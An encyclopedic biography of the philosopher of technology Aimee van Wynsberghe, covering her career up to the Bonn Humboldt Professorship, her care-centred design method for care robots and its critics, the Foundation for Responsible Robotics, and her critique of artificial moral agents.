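# Aimee van Wynsberghe: from care robot ethics to the Humboldt Professorship at Bonn

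## Education, posts and honours

Aimee van Wynsberghe (born 1981) is a Canadian philosopher of technology who works on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. Since February 2021 she has held the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Applied Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bonn, where she also directs the Institute for Science and Ethics. She trained first as a cell biologist and turned to ethics after working with surgical robots as a student.

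Her doctoral work was on care robots, which take part in the relationship between nurse and patient, for example by lifting or feeding patients. She argued that designers should build them around the values of good care. She later argued that the people who design, sell, use and regulate robots should be held responsible for what robots do, and criticised attempts to build machines that make moral judgements. At Bonn she has mainly worked on what she calls Sustainable AI, which covers both using AI for environmental and social goals and the harm caused by making and running AI systems.

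### From cell biology to ethics

Van Wynsberghe comes from London, Ontario, and began her studies in musical theatre at Sheridan College. She told Jason Winders for *The Advent of Ethical Robotics* (2016), a profile in her university's alumni magazine, that she left because she wanted "more intellectual stimulation". She then enrolled in cell biology at the University of Western Ontario with medical school in mind. In her second year she toured Canadian Surgical Technologies & Advanced Robotics (CSTAR), a centre for robotic surgery that had opened in 2000. She became one of its first research assistants and worked there for three summers. Western News, the university's news service, places the start of the job in her third year, which is compatible with the profile if some months passed between the tour and the job.

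CSTAR was a joint venture of the university, a hospital group and a health research institute, and its staff developed and tested computer-assisted surgery. Van Wynsberghe joined a team testing a robot for tele-surgery, in which the surgeon operates from a distance. The team had a procedure for checking whether the robot worked, and she began to wonder whether a similar one existed for everything else about remote surgery, such as how doctors and nurses would deal with patients they had never met. Winders reports that she also asked how a surgeon felt about working with "this huge robot" and how a patient felt about letting it in. Christopher Schlachta, the surgeon who directed the centre, told her he could not answer these questions and suggested that she study ethics. She has credited those conversations with her whole later career. A surgeon's support mattered to her because it made it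 safe to raise doubts in a clinical laboratory.

She completed her bachelor's degree in 2006 and left for Europe. She earned a master's degree in applied ethics from the Catholic University of Leuven in 2007. In 2008 she earned a second master's, in bioethics, with distinction, through Erasmus Mundus, a European Union scheme for joint degrees. These dates come from the curriculum vitae on her institute's website, the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* (2023), and match those in *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, her member profile at Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The Leopoldina profile mistakenly places Leuven in the Netherlands instead of Belgium.

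### Twente and Delft

She received her doctorate in applied ethics from the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 2012, with a thesis on an ethical framework for designing care robots. The thesis was nominated for the Georges Giralt Award, which goes to the best European doctoral thesis in robotics, an unusual distinction for a work of philosophy. She stayed at Twente as a postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2014 and as an assistant professor in the philosophy department from 2014 to 2017. In 2015 she was a visiting fellow at the University of Washington's Information School in Seattle and helped found the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Her first book, *Healthcare Robots: Ethics, Design and Implementation*, had been published by the spring of 2016.

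In 2017 she moved to the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management at the Technical University of Delft as a tenure-track assistant professor. She became director of the faculty's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 2019 and a tenured associate professor in 2020. When the University of Bonn (2020) announced her appointment, it credited her with a "full professorship" at Delft. However, her institute's curriculum vitae, the academy's profile and *Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a short biography by the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which funded her move to Bonn, all list her as an associate professor there. The announcement was almost certainly wrong, so Bonn was her first full professorship.

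She did a lot of work outside the university during her Delft years. She worked for the consultancy Deloitte as an expert on digital ethics (2019 to 2020) and as a fellow of its Centre for the Edge (2019 to 2021). She served as a rapporteur on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, co-founded the Dutch organisation ALLAI in 2019, and sat on the World Economic Forum's council on AI and humanity from 2020 to 2022. Bonn cited her policy work and research when it introduced her to the public.

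### The Humboldt Professorship

The Humboldt Professorship is the largest award of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany. Since 2008 the foundation has used money from the federal research ministry to grant up to ten a year to academics established abroad who agree to move to a German university for the long term. Van Wynsberghe received hers through an additional line for artificial intelligence. The German science news service idw reported in *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for Artificial Intelligence coming* (2019) that the foundation planned up to 30 such chairs by 2024 as its contribution to the government's AI strategy.

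The award was worth 5 million euros over five years for experimental researchers and 3.5 million for theoretical ones. As a philosopher, she received the smaller sum. Holders spend the money mainly on a research team and equipment, according to FAU's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship*, a guide from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The host university keeps 15 percent, or 525,000 euros of a 3.5 million euro award, as a lump sum to spend at its discretion on recruiting and retaining the professor. The holder may also draw a personal income of up to 180,000 euros a year from the award, under the July 2024 edition of the programme's rules, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship*. Drawing that maximum for five years would leave about 2.1 million euros for staff and research. Her actual budget may have been quite different, since the university can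 pay part of the salary itself.

A German university must nominate candidates for the Humboldt Professorship through its rector or president; researchers cannot apply themselves. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation judges both the candidate's record and the university's plans. The university must explain how the candidate fits its strategy and guarantee a permanent post after the funding ends. Independent reviewers assess each nomination over about six months, and a committee of academics then decides by a two-thirds majority. Eight of the 19 nominees in van Wynsberghe's round were selected, according to the foundation's announcement, *New Alexander von Humboldt Professors selected* (2020). The foundation puts the usual success rate at about one in four.

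Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, had worked with van Wynsberghe for many years. The university's announcement described him as "key in her nomination", whereas its Center for Science and Thought wrote, in *Alexander von Humboldt-professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2021* (2020), that he had nominated her himself. Under the nomination rules he could not formally have done so, and he is better described as the colleague who championed her candidacy. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation names Michael Hoch, the university's rector, as her host, as one would expect for a nomination that had to pass through the rector's office.

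Bonn had reasons beyond her publications for choosing van Wynsberghe. It created the chair for her appointment, and said that a professorship in the applied ethics of AI would put it at the front of "humancentric" AI in Europe. It also planned for her to direct the Institute for Science and Ethics. Bonn's status as a University of Excellence, a title in Germany's national funding competition, rests partly on six alliances between faculties, and the university attached her work to one of them. Gabriel praised her for working across disciplines and with outside organisations, and added that she and her team showed AI research not to be "a male domain". Van Wynsberghe said she wanted to make Bonn the world centre for research on Sustainable AI. These statements are promotional, but they closely match the selection criteria. The foundation wanted universities to use the award to build up a field,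 and Bonn could offer one that hardly existed elsewhere.

She started on 1 February 2021. Western News gives January, but the foundation's record of the sponsorship and Bonn's announcement in November 2020 both give the February date. She formally received the award at a ceremony in Berlin in May 2022, where the federal research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, and the foundation's president presented awards to 21 researchers. The university noted in *Aimee van Wynsberghe awarded in Berlin* (2022) that it was the first such ceremony to include professors from the AI line.

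Western News also called her, incorrectly, the first woman to receive a Humboldt Professorship. The biologist Ulrike Gaul was chosen more than a decade earlier, in the first group of winners. LMU (2008), the Munich university that nominated Gaul, announced that group in October 2008; the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Ulrike Gaul* lists her under 2009. Margaret Crofoot and Anke Hoeffler followed at Konstanz in 2017 and 2018. By the time van Wynsberghe's selection became public, the foundation counted 84 professors, 15 of them women. Two other women, the historian of science Andrea Bréard and the roboticist Angela Schoellig, won in the same round as van Wynsberghe.

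Schoellig and van Wynsberghe, both chosen for AI chairs in autumn 2020, appear to have been the first women in the AI line, which may explain the mistake. The first two professors in that line were Peter Dayan and Daniel Rückert, according to the foundation's *New Alexander von Humboldt Professorships granted* (2019), and the next round went to five men, according to its July 2020 release.

#### After the first five years

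The Bonn professorship was permanent by design, because every nominating university had to promise a tenured post after the award ended, usually at grade W3, the highest on the German professorial pay scale. Western News described it as a "five-year appointment", which would have had it end in January 2026, but only the award money had a five-year term. According to the University of Konstanz's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation*, the university finances the chair after those five years. The 2024 rules also allow the funding period to be extended by up to two years.

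Public listings indicate that van Wynsberghe is still at Bonn. The Humboldt Foundation lists her as a full professor there, and the Leopoldina, which elected her in 2025, lists both her chair and her directorship as "since 2021", with no end date. *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a page from the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research institute where she is a principal investigator for trustworthy AI, also lists her in the Bonn chair. It deserves less weight because it still lists her as a member of the European Commission's expert group, on which her service ended in 2020. None of the three listings shows who has paid for the chair since February 2026. It could be the university, as the scheme intends, or the foundation under an extension.

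Universities can request much more for later holders. Under the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's terms for the *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship*, in force since 2026, they can request up to 10 million euros over seven years, and the amount no longer depends on whether the work is theoretical or experimental. The foundation chose eight more professors on these terms from 13 nominees in November 2026 (*Neu ausgewählte Humboldt-Professuren*, 2026).

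### Grants and honours

Van Wynsberghe won her first large personal grant, a Veni, in 2015 while at Twente. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) gives Veni grants to researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, and lets them choose their own subject. She received 250,000 euros, the maximum according to the University of Groningen's *Veni grants awarded to Klaske Glashouwer and Gert Stulp* (2015). Utrecht University's *Four young researchers at Faculty of Science to receive Veni grant* reports that the money covers three years of research and that 161 grants were awarded nationally in a single round, so a Veni is a sign of promise more than of eminence. Van Wynsberghe proposed to examine whether anyone tests the ethical aspects of robots while developing and introducing them, and to design a new ethical approach for service robots, according to the University of Twente's *Veni grant for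 four young UT students*. The project in effect extended her question from CSTAR to robots outside the operating theatre.

She received further grants of 9,000 pounds from the British Academy in 2018 and 250,000 euros through a collaboration with the retail group Ahold Delhaize in 2019. Her curriculum vitae also lists 200,000 euros from the NWO's Gravitation programme in 2020. She also worked as a researcher on two larger European projects, one of them on how the values behind a technology change over time.

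Official biographies are most often unclear about van Wynsberghe's 2018 honour. Both Bonn and the Humboldt Foundation say she received the "L'Oréal UNESCO For Women in Science award", a name most readers will connect with the international prize. That prize goes to five eminent scientists a year, one for each world region, and the Fondation L'Oréal's *L'Oréal-UNESCO For Women in Science 2018* (2018) lists the winners as Heather Zar, Mee-mann Chang, Caroline Dean, Amy Austin and Janet Rossant.

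Van Wynsberghe won the Dutch For Women in Science fellowship, which the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) announced on 14 November 2018 in *For Women in Science Fellowships Awarded* (2018). Two women a year receive up to 25,000 euros and a stay at the institute in Amsterdam, free of teaching and administration. The scheme is for women in the life sciences between three and ten years past the doctorate, so NIAS presented her as a life scientist, though her only degree in the field was the one from Western. The notice also swaps the two winners' employers, placing her at a health research institute and the other winner at Delft. Her project was about touch between people and robots. Researchers had studied whether such contact was safe, and she wanted to know how it affects human sensory experience and how designers should take that into account.

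After van Wynsberghe came to Germany, the Academy of Sciences and Literature in Mainz elected her in 2022, and the Leopoldina, the national academy, elected her in 2025. The Leopoldina placed her in its engineering sciences section, although the Humboldt Foundation lists her under practical philosophy. The placement reflects her readership, since her arguments are largely addressed to people who build things. Also in 2025, she joined an expert group on AI and sustainability at the federal environment ministry.

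She has also been a founding editor of the journal *AI and Ethics* since 2020. Editors of a new journal help decide what counts as a contribution to a young field. Her 2021 article "Sustainable AI: AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI", published in the journal, set out the programme she had brought to Bonn. Since 2025 she has edited a book series on the philosophy and ethics of AI for Springer Nature.

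## Care robots and design for the values of care

In her doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care* (2012), van Wynsberghe asked how to design and introduce care robots so that they support the fundamental values in care. Her supervisor was Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at Twente. At the time, supporters of care robots argued that patients need care around the clock, that some suffer abuse from human carers, and that health services will run short of staff. Opponents feared that robots would lower the standard of care, displace care workers or leave them with fewer skills, and devalue both carer and patient.

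Van Wynsberghe found both cases strong but concluded that neither settled the question in general. She conceded that care looks better with a human present. But a human carer may not give ideal care, so comparing a robot with an ideal nurse does not show that patients will be worse off with the robot.

The answer also depends on the robot. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft, later wrote *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015) with van Wynsberghe. Their examples of care robots included the da Vinci surgical robot; the TUG, which delivers sheets and medicines around a hospital; and Paro, a robot seal for companionship. These machines have no appearance or ability in common. "You need to reassess each case individually," van Wynsberghe said in *Designing robots with care*, a University of Twente news item about her thesis defence. Other scholars had called for a framework for making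 such judgements, but by her account nobody had produced one.

### Values from care ethics

She took the outline of her method from value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues had developed for computer systems. It assumes that using a technology promotes some values and undermines others, so designers should treat moral values as requirements from the beginning, as they do safety or cost. Value-sensitive design combines conceptual work on what the values mean, empirical work on how the people affected understand them, and technical work on which features of the device help or hinder them.

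Friedman's method came with a list of 13 values, but critics said that it gave no moral grounds for choosing them, so a design team could follow every step and still build in the wrong values. Van Wynsberghe presented care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD) as an answer to this criticism. She chose care ethics as its moral basis because it already had a place in healthcare, though she accepted that another moral theory, such as consequentialism, could also supply the grounds. Care ethics starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities instead of universal rules.

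Her main source was the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who described care in 1993 as a practice that joins thought and action. Tronto divided care into four phases and attached a value to each.

| Phase | Value | What it asks of the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Notice that someone has a need |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Take on the task of meeting it |
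| Care-giving | Competence | Do the work well enough to meet it |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Find out how the person received the care and what they need next |

Van Wynsberghe replaced responsiveness with reciprocity. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) attribute the substitution to her emphasis on the exchange between carer and patient. The substitution later affected which activities her method could cover.

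She worked through the method in *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, a slide talk from her Twente years. There she also gathered values, including dignity, compassion and human touch, from the World Health Organization, a nursing home's mission statement and the literature on care ethics. She held that all of them fell under Tronto's four values or were analogous to them. This was optimistic, because three of the four describe what a good carer does, and a patient's right to make choices that the carer dislikes does not obviously follow from them. In their 2015 paper, she and Santoni de Sio acknowledged that care ethicists had traditionally played down individual autonomy.

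The talk used bathing to explain how values appear in the details of care. A nurse protects the patient's privacy by drawing the curtain, builds trust by chatting, and shows competence by getting the water temperature and the pressure of her hands right. The trust matters after the bath, because a patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take medicine. Handing one task to a machine can therefore harm another later in the day, so van Wynsberghe insisted that designers study whole practices and not isolated tasks.

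### Five components and two lifting robots

Her framework has five components. The first is the context, such as a hospital ward, nursing home or private home, with its routines, resources and culture. The second is the practice, such as lifting, feeding or delivering medicine. The third is the actors, among whom she counted the nurse, the patient, any relatives involved and equipment such as the bed. The fourth is the type of robot and its capabilities, especially whether it assists or replaces the carer. The fifth is how the four care values appear in the practice. An evaluator describes the practice as it is, then with the robot present, and compares the two.

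Van Wynsberghe's talk applied this to lifting a patient in a nursing home, where nurses already used a mechanical lift operated by remote control. The nurse was present but did not touch the patient, and could hardly make eye contact because the patient hung high above while the nurse watched the controls. It was unclear whether the nurse was paying attention to the patient or the machine. The machine controlled the angle and speed skilfully but had no social skill, and the nurse still judged whether and when the lifting was complete.

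She then compared two robots that could help lift patients. RI-MAN, from the Japanese research institute Riken, lifted patients autonomously. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, was an exoskeleton that took some of the weight while a person did the lifting. With RI-MAN, all four values passed to the robot. The patient lost human touch, eye contact and conversation, and learned to trust the robot, which raised the question of whether the patient would later trust the human carer. With HAL, attentiveness and reciprocity stayed between nurse and patient. The nurse and the robot shared competence and responsibility, since the nurse had to master the device and the device did part of the work.

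Van Wynsberghe judged HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, where carers need to build trust and need relief from heavy work. She thought RI-MAN could be acceptable in private homes. By her criteria, HAL also improved on the mechanical lift already in use because it returned the nurse's hands and attention to the patient. The evidence is weak for an assumption her argument depends on, that trust formed during lifting carries over into later care. The assumption is plausible, but she inferred it from the nature of the practice and did not measure it with patients using either robot.

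### Designing the wee-bot

Van Wynsberghe also wanted the method to guide the design of robots that did not yet exist. Her example was the "wee-bot", which she devised during her doctoral research and specified in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (2013). Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine samples to test for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through skin, and nurses often lack the time to put on protective clothing. A robot could spare them this exposure, but one that did the whole job alone would also remove the nurse from part of the child's care.

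Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's design deals with this by making the robot wait for the nurse. The robot travels to the patient's room by itself but needs a signal that the nurse is present before continuing. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin and never attaches to the patient's body. It then returns to the nurse, confirms again that the nurse is there, and reports that it has the sample. The nurse decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it run the test and forward the result to the cancer specialist. The nurse therefore knows that the sample has been collected and remains responsible for passing on the result.

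In this case the care values produced definite technical requirements, which most ethical guidelines for robots do not. Van Wynsberghe concluded from the exercise that ethics can enter the design of a care robot, and it did show that a designer can turn care values into a specification. But the wee-bot was still hypothetical in 2015, so nobody could say whether nurses using it would stay attentive or simply press a button. The nurse also has to be there at the start and the end, so the robot removes the exposure but may save little time. A hospital that bought it to cope with a staff shortage would therefore have a reason to disable the confirmations.

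### Later changes to the method

The 2015 paper added a tool from the philosophy of action, which Santoni de Sio had first used with other colleagues in the debate about performance-enhancing technologies. It distinguishes goal-directed activities, which people do for a result outside the activity, such as driving to work, from practice-oriented activities, which people do for their own sake, such as playing sport or spending an evening with friends. Most activities have both aspects, and the same behaviour can be correctly described in several ways. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man moving a handle up and down is pumping water, contracting his muscles and doing his job.

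Lifting a patient is both transport and a moment of human contact, and Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe considered both descriptions legitimate. An older person who sees lifting as a way to get to the wheelchair may reasonably prefer a machine, while one who values the contact may reasonably refuse it, even if it is safer. Further analysis will not settle this disagreement, so they preferred to leave the choice to the person being lifted.

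This weakened the basis of her earlier verdict, which had assumed that lifting is a practice that builds trust. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2015 paper accepted that nursing homes cannot follow every resident's preference, and she had recommended HAL for nursing homes and hospitals. The paper also warned that institutions that own robots may, for financial reasons, use them on everyone, so patients who want human carers need political and economic protection to have a real choice.

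The distinction gave clearer results for urine samples, because collecting the sample can be physically separated from the rest of the nurse's work. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argued that a hospital may delegate the goal-directed part of a care activity to a robot as long as it does not also delegate the practice-oriented part. The wee-bot meets this condition by keeping the nurse involved.

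In 2016 van Wynsberghe extended the method to service robots, which work outside factories in places such as homes, shops and farms. She set two conditions for using it. First, the robot must enter a practice that responds to a need, meaning something a person cannot survive or be well without. Second, carer and recipient must meet that need through a reciprocal interaction in which the recipient takes part intentionally. A robot bartender fails the first condition because beer, unlike water, is a want rather than a need. A robot that disinfects a factory meets a need but fails the second condition because the factory does not take part intentionally. A milking robot meets both conditions, since the cow walks up to it to be milked.

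The second condition, reciprocity, is a problem because van Wynsberghe accepted that infants and people in a coma cannot interact reciprocally in her sense, though they need and deserve care. If reciprocity is necessary, the method does not cover nursing an unconscious patient, which most people would regard as a clear case of care, even though it covers milking cows. Tronto's original value of responsiveness causes less trouble, because a carer can be responsive to a baby who stops crying when fed, whether or not the baby means to communicate anything.

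She also described four ways a robot might affect reciprocity. It may leave the exchange between two people unchanged, as an office delivery robot usually does. It may improve the exchange, as when a telepresence robot connects distant colleagues, or damage it, as when a robot replaces a waiter. Fourth, a robot with enough artificial intelligence might become a partner in the exchange. She told designers of new robots to aim for one of the first two outcomes, but called the last the most interesting case for future work.

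The 2016 paper had treated a reciprocating robot as something to evaluate when it arrived. By the time van Wynsberghe published *Social robots and the risks to reciprocity* (2022), roboticists were deliberately designing robots that people would perceive as reciprocating. She had become much more critical and questioned whether designers should pursue the appearance of reciprocity at all. She argued that reciprocity has value in itself. Between individuals it means mutual care, including care for those who give it, and across a society it is a foundation of justice. The journal issue's *Introduction* (2022) quotes her objection that designers of such robots use reciprocity merely as an instrument to make people accept the product. She preferred robots that support reciprocity between people.

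### Critics and tests

A designer who follows CCVSD knows which values to look for but may not know what to do when they conflict. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, objected that van Wynsberghe's approach, and the work by Tronto on which she relied, lacked guiding principles. They proposed two, autonomy and vulnerability, to guide decisions and help justify them without dictating the answer. They did not propose strict rules because rules conflict, and a robot ordered to protect its patient might try to stop a surgeon from operating.

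Part of this criticism does not apply to van Wynsberghe's work. Pirni and colleagues discuss CCVSD as a way of programming moral behaviour into machines, but she had written in 2016 that it concerned the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not of robots. She and Santoni de Sio had also already allowed for autonomy. But the problem of conflicting values remains, because she described care ethics as a starting point for analysis and said that designers must then weigh consequences and duties, without saying how. Pirni and colleagues similarly did not work out how to turn their two principles into technical requirements.

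*Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin, 2024) raises a different problem, which concerns care workers more than patients. It draws on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's concept of emotional labour, the work of managing feelings as part of a paid job. Hochschild studied flight attendants, who had to display emotions they did not feel, whereas care workers often feel the emotions they show, and many find their bond with patients the best part of the job. This satisfaction can hide exploitation, because employers benefit from the workers' commitment while leaving them with poor pay and conditions.

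Liedo and colleagues credit van Wynsberghe with showing how a robot can affect a nurse's emotional care for a patient, but argue that she paid too little attention to the burden this care places on the nurse. In 2013 Tronto added a fifth phase of care, "caring with", which concerns trust, solidarity and the fair distribution of care work across society. Van Wynsberghe's thesis came too early to include this phase, but later versions of her method also omit it.

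The objection is strong, as the lifting example shows. HAL scores well because it relieves the nurse's body and keeps her in contact with the patient. A manager could respond by giving her more patients to lift per shift, and the comparison of the two robots would stay the same. Van Wynsberghe could include workloads under "context", but describing them would not change them, and a design team has little power over staffing or wages. The 2015 warning about economic pressure is the closest to a reply, but it was about protecting patients' choices, not workers' conditions.

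The method also went largely untested for more than a decade. Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues knew of no empirical study that had followed it, although many researchers had cited or adapted it. Yuan and colleagues had made a similar observation a year earlier. They suggested this was because designers struggle to predict how a robot will affect a care setting, and older people and carers cannot easily help them if they have never seen one in use. Yuan and colleagues used the framework to review 18 existing studies of humanoid robots in residential care and found that the robots could not match the attentiveness of human carers and sometimes added to the carers' burdens.

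Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, set out to fill the gap with a field study in Austria. They interviewed six care workers in a care home and in home care, and held three workshops in which a care worker and a resident discussed good care using cards based on van Wynsberghe's framework. Ten people took part, seven of them care workers. The researchers kept her components of context, practice and actors, but let participants say what good care meant to them instead of imposing Tronto's values. Their themes included trust built through routine and reciprocity, which fits her account, and care workers' care for themselves, which supports the criticism by Liedo and colleagues. The team then wrote six fictional scenes about robots in care. They did not build a robot, so the study tested the method as a way of understanding care but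 not of designing machines.

Landuyt (2026) tested CCVSD more fully in a master's thesis in mechanical engineering at TU Delft, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*. Landuyt applied it at the robotics company Heemskerk Innovative Technology while developing software to help a PAL Tiago mobile robot move politely around people. Landuyt argued that engineers had the will to act ethically but lacked the tools to turn care values into technical decisions.

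The project ran into three problems. First, interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the care values differently, so Landuyt drew up a hierarchy that translated each value into technical constraints. Second, the original method skipped the stage at which engineers write and adjust the software. Landuyt added standard engineering steps so that the team would record its technical trade-offs as ethical decisions instead of leaving them as unnoticed defaults. Third, when 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared versions of the robot's behaviour, their judgements of the same behaviour varied with the care setting.

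The last result supports van Wynsberghe's insistence on judging robots case by case, but it is inconvenient for a company that wants to sell the same robot to many institutions. Engineers on the project said the added tools helped them organise knowledge they had previously used without stating it. This is modest evidence that a company can use the method once someone has supplied the missing engineering steps, since it comes from one piece of software and from engineers who had worked with Landuyt. The project did not test whether patients receive better care from a robot designed this way.

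## Responsible robotics and the case against artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe's method for care robots helped only if designers chose to use it. By 2015 so many robots were on the market that academic research "didn't feel enough", she later told the journalist Caroline Ring in *Why Robotics Needs Responsibility*, an interview published by the Volkswagen Foundation. She wanted to reach the public and policymakers directly. With Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who had lobbied the United Nations against autonomous weapons, she launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in London on 11 December 2015. She became its president and he chaired its executive board.

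### The foundation and its work

The founding members came from robotics, engineering, law and philosophy. IBTimes UK counted 22 of them, while the Science Media Centre's *media launch of Foundation for Responsible Robotics* gives 25. Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus, and Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, spoke alongside the two founders at the press briefing.

The founders complained that governments and companies were investing in robots while paying little attention to the social consequences. They pointed to forecasts of mass unemployment, robots with cameras that watched old people at home, and childcare robots that children might become unhealthily attached to. Noel Sharkey said they were less worried about artificial intelligence taking over the world than about "the big dumb robots". Sauer (2016) reports in *ICRAC and the responsible robotics revolution* that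 the founders planned to write codes of conduct for research, design and manufacturing, and to press for new policies and laws.

Van Wynsberghe stated the foundation's central claim in a line that *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy* (Parkin, 2015) quoted at the launch: "Robots are only as responsible as the humans who build and use them." She later gave the example of online shopping, where warehouse workers reportedly skip bathroom breaks to keep up with the robots that fetch the goods. She blamed the company's leaders, who choose how to run the warehouse, rather than the robots. The claim rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among a designer, an owner and a user who each contributed to the harm. Sharkey's demand for "a clear chain of accountability" was meant to address that problem, but it required laws,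 which the foundation could call for but not pass.

The foundation attracted most attention with a consultation on sex robots. In 2017 the Foundation for Responsible Robotics published *Our Sexual Future with Robots*, which van Wynsberghe wrote with Sharkey, Scott Robbins and Eleanor Hancock. They asked seven questions:

1. Would people have sex with a robot?
2. What kind of relationship could they have with one?
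3. Would robot sex workers and brothels be acceptable?
4. Would sex robots change how society sees gender?
5. Could intimacy with robots make people more isolated?
6. Could the robots help with sexual healing and therapy?
7. Would they help to reduce sex crimes?

The results of the surveys they collected differed widely on the first question. In a poll of 1,000 American adults, 9 percent said they would have sex with a robot. In a study of 100 Americans, two thirds of the men favoured using sex robots and almost two thirds of the women opposed it. Of 229 heterosexual men who had seen pictures of such robots, 40.3 percent could imagine buying one within five years. The consultation concluded that there would be a market, but these figures are a poor guide to its size. Favouring the use of sex robots or wanting to try one is different from imagining a purchase, and few respondents had ever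 encountered a sex robot. All the surveys came from Western countries.

The summary also overstated one result by reporting that men found pictures of robots in underwear as attractive as pictures of women. That finding came from a reaction-time test on 41 men, whereas the 229 men who were asked directly rated the robots less attractive.

The consultation answered the second question more carefully. Robots cannot feel affection, so a user can have at most a "fictive" relationship with one, in which the user supplies the robot's side, knowingly or not. The consultation cited men who already described themselves as attached to motionless dolls. It identified the deception of vulnerable people as the main ethical problem and suggested that regulators look at how manufacturers advertise.

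The four presented the consultation as a summary of opinions, not as the foundation's position. The foundation did, however, call it unethical to experiment with childlike sex robots. Van Wynsberghe told Ring that the consultation had drawn hundreds of thousands of responses, that the foundation had spoken at the Council of Europe, and that it had worked with a US senator on the CREEPER Act, a bill against owning and distributing childlike sex robots. The foundation's 2018 report on drones had a more positive purpose, describing uses outside commerce such as carrying medicines and vaccines to places that rescuers cannot reach on foot after a disaster.

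#### The quality mark

The foundation's most ambitious project was a quality mark for robots and AI products. "What Fairtrade did for coffee, we aim to do for robotics," van Wynsberghe said in the Intelligent Automation Network's *A robot is a sophisticated toaster*. The consultancy Deloitte joined as a partner and offered its experience in auditing, risk and law. Verdict reported that the partners planned to rate each product out of three and show the result on a small sticker. They would consider safety, security, environmental protection and the treatment of workers. Sharkey also wanted to ask whether a company had thought about the effects on society before anyone challenged it. A small group of companies would try the scheme first.

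A mark of this kind gives companies a commercial reason to behave well even when no law requires it, but only if buyers recognise the mark and trust whoever awards it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics' petition for the mark, *Don’t let AI and robot companies take away your rights*, promised "independent scrutiny from those without vested interests" and gained 214 supporters. Deloitte was an awkward choice for independent scrutiny because it sells services to the kind of companies it would have helped to rate. Van Wynsberghe herself worked for Deloitte from 2019.

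Sharkey hoped to have the scheme running within a year. In her 2019 interview, van Wynsberghe said she and Deloitte were still trying to turn principles into criteria. Neither Verdict nor RoboValley, a Dutch robotics network that also carried the announcement, named a company in the pilot or a product with the mark, and it is unclear whether the foundation ever awarded the mark.

It is also unclear whether the foundation is still active. By 2019 the philosopher Shannon Vallor was directing it with van Wynsberghe. The *Photo and Bio* page on van Wynsberghe's website, written after her appointment at Bonn, still calls her co-director, but it also lists her as a current member of an EU expert group whose work ended in 2020. The name "responsible robotics" is still in use. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a 2023 seminar at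 Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where roboticists, social scientists and philosophers discussed the subject.

### Should anyone build a moral machine?

If people must answer for what robots do, a robot that makes its own moral judgements is a problem. Researchers in machine ethics try to build such robots, which they call artificial moral agents. Earlier critics had argued that building them was impossible or wrong. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) instead examined the reasons machine ethicists gave for building them. The article appeared online in 2018 and in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2019. Robbins was then also a researcher at Delft.

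They defined an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about the morality of a situation, beyond safety and security, without real-time human input. They named six reasons for building one and also rebutted a seventh, complexity.

Two replies went through the reasons in order. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate answers from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagreed with one another. In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Ryan defended artificial moral agents for some purposes and in some settings.

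Both replies use the philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its programmers made it pay out the right amount without giving it a principle of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles in some form and uses them to choose an action. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Most of the dispute concerns explicit agents, because implicit agents such as safe cash machines are uncontroversial and nobody knows how to build a full agent.

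#### Inevitability

Machine ethicists argued that robots will need moral reasoning because they will inevitably enter situations with moral stakes, such as hospitals and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agreed that robots will enter these situations but denied that they therefore need moral reasoning. If every device that might harm someone needed it, they argued, so would an internet-connected kettle that could leak its owner's data. A machine can be present in a morally serious situation without having a moral role, just as a therapy dog can work in a care home without being expected to reason ethically. Their main example was Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, while the human operator still decides what to do.

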